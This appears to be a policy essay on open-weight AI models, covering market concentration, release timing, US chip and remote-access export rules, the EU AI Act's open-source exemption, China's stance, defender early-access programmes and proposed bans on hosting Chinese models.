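The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small competitors. Suppose 20 hosts each have 5% of a market and all run the same base model. The index for hosts is 20 × 0.05², or 0.05, which is very competitive, but the index for base models is 1. If the hosts all rent from one cloud company, the index for cloud providers is also 1.

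Longpre and colleagues found that downloads on Hugging Face became much less concentrated from 2022, when people began making their own versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and more concentrated again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users. They also found a growing divide in computing power, as a minority with powerful hardware moved to very large models while the typical user stayed with small ones. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million.

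A large company can also use free releases to shape a market. If a good model is free, competitors can't charge much for a similar one, which suits a company that earns its money elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations attributes this kind of motive to Meta, which has given away some models and kept its most advanced ones. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese releases to the telecoms company Huawei's strategy abroad, arguing that the free weights draw customers into paying for everything around them. The comparison is imperfect, because a customer can move a file of weights to another host far more easily than it can replace a telephone network. Customers depend more on the tools around the model and on the next release.

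Openness therefore lets more organisations adapt a model, host it and leave a supplier. It gives them much less say over which base models exist, because few can pay to train one. Interconnects expects a few companies to dominate closed frontier models, as they do cloud computing, while open models create more value in total but spread it across many companies. If so, income would be shared more widely, but a few firms would still own the strongest systems.

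### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

In 2025 OpenAI released open weights that were weaker than its best closed model, and Meta suggested that it might keep its most advanced models closed. Both cited safety. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) argues that a permanent gap between open and closed models would leave businesses and public agencies renting essential technology from a handful of companies, unable to inspect or adapt it. Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, thinks governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Filters in applications, banks that block payments and suppliers that control dangerous materials also limit harm. Brooks would accept a requirement that outsiders test a model before release.

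Brooks wrote that even the best models gave malicious people only "negligible advantages". That premise became much less credible a year later, when GLM-5.3 was turning known software flaws into working attacks. The argument about dependence doesn't rely on it, but now has to be weighed against a more serious danger.

The main reply is that delay gives defenders time, as the restricted release of Mythos Preview did. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers while governments and companies invest in safeguards and prepare society for misuse. This time helps only if defenders use it, and a rival's release can cut it short.

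Delaying every open release by three months would also put users of open models permanently three months further behind. On Mozilla's figures, closed models would then handle tasks about 2.5 times as long as open ones could, instead of 1.7 times, a considerable handicap for firms that compete using open models. Delaying only models that cross a specific danger threshold, with a fixed end date, would give defenders most of the same time without affecting the majority of releases. It would still hold back the strongest open models, which are the ones Brooks most wants people to have.

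## How do governments and developers control the degree of openness?

Governments and developers can limit what goes into training a model, decide whether to release it, pressure the platforms that host it, regulate its use, or strengthen likely targets of attack. Controls on training and release come too late for a model whose weights are already public. The other three can still help, though a criminal with a private copy can ignore most rules about hosting and use. In early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all still allowed developers to release open weights, although members of the US Congress were pressing for tighter rules on Chinese models.

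### Chips and other training inputs

The United States already required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, to close that route. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

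Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold.

At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which is large enough to trigger the EU's strictest rules for AI models, but less than four days for a fine-tuning run of 10²³. A Chinese developer that stays under the licensing threshold can therefore keep making derivative models, but would struggle to train a new base model near the frontier. Data centres that share workloads count as one, though a developer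 might still rent from several that don't share them. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The long-term effect depends on how many chips China can make itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December) estimates that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between strict enforcement and deal-making.

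Enforcement often comes too late to affect a particular model. In July, a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Even if the official was right, the government could not have withdrawn the weights Moonshot published that month, though it could have punished the company.

Developers also train their models on the answers of other companies' closed models, a practice called distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning by stopping users from editing a conversation's history. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers face both pressure on distillation and the U.S. chip rule.

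Chip controls could also encourage openness. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If they release the weights, other companies can run the models for customers, often on American hardware. Bresnick (2026) argues in the Fortune article *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American data centres thereby help Chinese models to spread. The November rule doesn't seem to prevent this, because an American company that runs GLM-5.3 for American customers isn't providing computing to a Chinese company.

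### American policy on releases

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence then available did not justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking than the best open models of 2024, so the advice to monitor has held up better than the advice not to restrict.

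In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded published weights. This exclusion was practical because nobody can contain the distribution of weights once they are public, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains. The Trump administration declined to enforce the requirement, and the chip rule of November 2026 abolished it.

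Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to encourage open models, but left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. The Department of Energy later started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open models.

The toughest American action so far was against closed models. *Open or Closed*, from the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), describes the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the first export control on a frontier model itself. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and led the company to switch off both models for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The government later lifted the controls.

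R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* goes slightly too far in concluding from this that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can count. The government got both models switched off within hours because one company controlled the servers. It failed only to block foreigners from using them while Americans kept their access.

The administration also reviews the safety of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary and reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the rules. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else.

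Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position. SiliconANGLE quotes him as calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* reports that he supports mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The post expresses concern that restrictions would mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. Testing every model above the same level of capability would ease that concern, but small developers would still be less able than Anthropic to afford the tests.

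A US law that required a licence to publish weights could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software challenged a similar export licence requirement. A federal appeals panel ruled that source code could be speech, though the court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. Weights are a harder case because people can't read them the way they read code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that the question is unsettled and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. These usually require officials to decide quickly and a court to review the decision promptly, which would leave officials less time to test a model.

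### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

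To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and basic information about its architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, or if its licence sets limits based on the number of users, as Llama's does. GLM-5.3's extra condition for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue might disqualify it too.

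The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. For the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, that gives

*6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴*

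This is about an eighth of the limit. Training Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the limit. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. A count of operations is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, because distillation, for instance, can make a model more capable without much additional training.

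These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, and can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, though if the model's weights are open, this would stop only the official downloads.

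The exemption is poorly suited to inherited flaws because it removes the duty to inform companies that build on the model, which are the most likely to inherit its defects. The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the changes take more than about a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Most people who make derivative models therefore have no duties under this part of the Act.

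### China's unsettled position

In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for the country to encourage openness in AI. Many people took this as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster points out that Xi next demanded that AI be secure and controllable. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI also gives development and security equal emphasis. It mainly covers services offered to the public in China, so it barely applies to a company that uploads weights for foreigners to download.

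Webster argues that Beijing could stop these releases but has so far chosen not to. The releases attract investment and goodwill, and bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with private models, because anyone trying to reach a large audience in China faces several layers of identity checks and surveillance. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to change the policy.

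When Webster wrote in mid-August, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but not released the weights. Their release two weeks later suggests that officials were willing to tolerate a considerable increase in hacking ability. That tolerance may have limits. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The government has known about inherited flaws since at least 2024, when an official Chinese framework on AI safety warned that security defects in a base model can pass to models built on it.

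### Letting a company choose the defenders

A developer can also keep a dangerous model closed and give it to defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The project's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports the open-source operating system Linux. They had a head start of about 20 weeks before the release of GLM-5.3, but this protected people only where repairs reached users in time.

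The main objection is that Anthropic, a private company, decides who gets protection. A regional hospital or a foreign water company may need it as much as Apple does. The objection is weaker for shared software, because when the Linux Foundation's programmers repair Linux, everyone who installs the update benefits. But that repair does not protect a hospital's own booking system, written years ago by a local contractor, and attackers can use GLM-5.3 against that system as soon as they have the weights.

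Governments can also interfere with the choice of participants. The June order also cut off the defenders who relied on Mythos 5. An independent body could choose the participants and reserve places for hospitals, utilities and volunteer maintainers, but it would still need the developer's cooperation and the government's permission.

Verified-user programmes give more people access to restricted functions. OpenAI gives verified security professionals more freedom to use its models for hacking work, and Z.ai restricts some functions of its own GLM-5.3 service to verified users. But people can get around identity checks. The House committees report that federal investigations found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers, and criminals could use the same methods. An operator that finds a false account on its service can close it.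 *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, favours releasing some weights only to verified users, but a developer could not take those weights back from someone who had passed the check under a false identity.

### Hosting platforms and the argument over a ban

American politicians have proposed several ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models. In Lawfare, Sharma describes a proposal to hold companies liable for hosting these models and quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying sanctions were "on the table".

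Another idea was to add more Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which names organisations to which Americans can't export certain goods without a licence. Z.ai's case suggests that this wouldn't have stopped American companies from using the laboratories' models without permission, although SiliconANGLE reports that it would in effect have done so. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, but Americans could still download the weights because the list mainly controls what they send to a company. Sanctions could go further by banning dealings with the company, including payments to its hosted service.

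The House committees argue for early action by comparing Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to find than a radio mast, because a company can download it, rename it and build it into another product. The committees say replacing a model can take months, though that is still easier than replacing a telephone network.

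Opponents of restricting open-weight models make several arguments. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* predicts that a ban on Chinese models would invite retaliation and give American firms less reason to innovate, and points to the higher prices that followed tariffs on Chinese electric cars. An essay in Just Security warns that if the United States shut down open-weight development, other countries would build on Chinese models instead. The Microsoft industry letter concedes that nobody can control weights after release but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

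Some of these arguments are about banning American releases, and others are about banning the use of Chinese models. An American company that stopped using GLM-5.3 would be safe from any flaws in it, but someone abroad could still use the model to attack the company. A ban on American releases would leave Chinese models in circulation. Neither ban would do much about copies that criminals already have.

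A hosting ban could make inherited flaws last longer. In the earlier invented example, hosts repaired a flawed model for 800 companies in 5 days, a total exposure of 4,000 deployment-days, while companies running their own copies took 70 days on average. If a ban closed those hosts and 58 of the 800 companies switched to private copies, their exposure would total about 4,060 deployment-days, even if the other 742 stopped using the model.

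Governments may gain more by working with the companies that host models than by targeting them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that these companies are often in the best position to deal with misuse. But they can act only on the models they run. In late September and early October, an attacker used an open-source attack tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, according to public reports cited by the House committees. A host could have cut off the attacker's access if it was running the model, but not if the attacker was using a private copy.

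In mid-October, Zhou found that the government had not put any laboratory on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Governments can also try to outcompete the models they distrust. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Closed developers could also sell American laboratories the right to distil their models. Better American models would give companies a reason to stop using flawed ones,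 which a ban alone doesn't do. But they would also add to the supply of capable open models, and the risk from these would depend largely on whether anyone finds safeguards that outsiders can't remove. A bill that advanced in Congress in September, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

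### Users and targets

Rules about use can apply to models that are already in circulation. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, make no exception for open-source systems, so an employer can't avoid them by downloading an open model. Such rules work on honest organisations that regulators can find and that have a reputation to protect, but neither rules nor licence terms are likely to deter a fraudster who is already breaking the law.

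The House committees also recommend finding out which models organisations are running. A bank could learn from an inventory that its customer-service software contains a derivative of a flawed model, but only if each supplier knew and disclosed the base model. Export controls can't provide this information. Another essay in Just Security argues that applying them to open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home.

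The final option is to make attacks less likely to succeed, whatever model the attacker has. Trump's AI Action Plan, for example, calls for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Someone who learned from a downloaded model how to make a pathogen would still need the DNA. Screening works equally well against a person who used a closed model or a textbook, but has no effect on hacking.

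For software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to list the components in their products, check those that come from others and provide security updates. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start in December 2027. Volunteers who publish code without making money from it are largely exempt, so most of the duties fall on companies that profit from the code.

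### Rules for models and rules for components

Most proposals would permit or forbid a model as a whole. Sharma, like Nobel and colleagues, favours assessing each component separately. A rule for the whole model is simpler and sometimes necessary. For example, if a model can build attacks and anyone can remove its safeguards, publishing its training data won't make it harmless.

But such a rule can miss flaws outside the model. The ShadowMQ flaw was in serving engines, the software that runs models, so a ban on Chinese weights would not have fixed any vulnerable server. A ban on all open models would also have covered Olmo, whose published training data helps outsiders trace the causes of its flaws. Rules for individual components could restrict dangerous weights, require disclosure about training data and set security standards for serving engines.

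The table compares the main controls by whether they slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and whether they reduce copied vulnerabilities.

| Control | Slows harmful diffusion? | Reduces copied vulnerabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and remote computing | Yes, for future base models | No |
| Blocks on distillation | Somewhat, for future models | Hardly, since most inherited flaws come through copied weights and code |
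| Required tests before release | Yes, if a failed test can stop the release | Yes, if testers look for flaws and developers fix them |
| Early access for defenders | Yes, until an open model catches up | Yes, where defenders repair shared code |
| Ban on hosting | Among ordinary users, much less among criminals | Uncertain, because some users would move to private copies |
| Inventories of models in use | No | Yes, if someone acts on them |
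| Security duties for software makers | No, but attacks succeed less often | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | No, but it makes one kind of harm less likely | No |

The chip rule and the blocks on distillation therefore address only the spread of capabilities. Most sanctions on laboratories would do the same, unless they led companies to drop a flawed model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Even there, they would not repair a flawed model that a company already uses.

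Rules for individual components are harder to write and enforce. A regulator would need experts in chips, data and software security, and a developer could follow every rule and still produce a dangerous system. The work would also need funding. SGLang's maintainers repeatedly failed to answer warnings about serious flaws, and a legal duty to reply would not by itself give an overstretched project more people to fix them.
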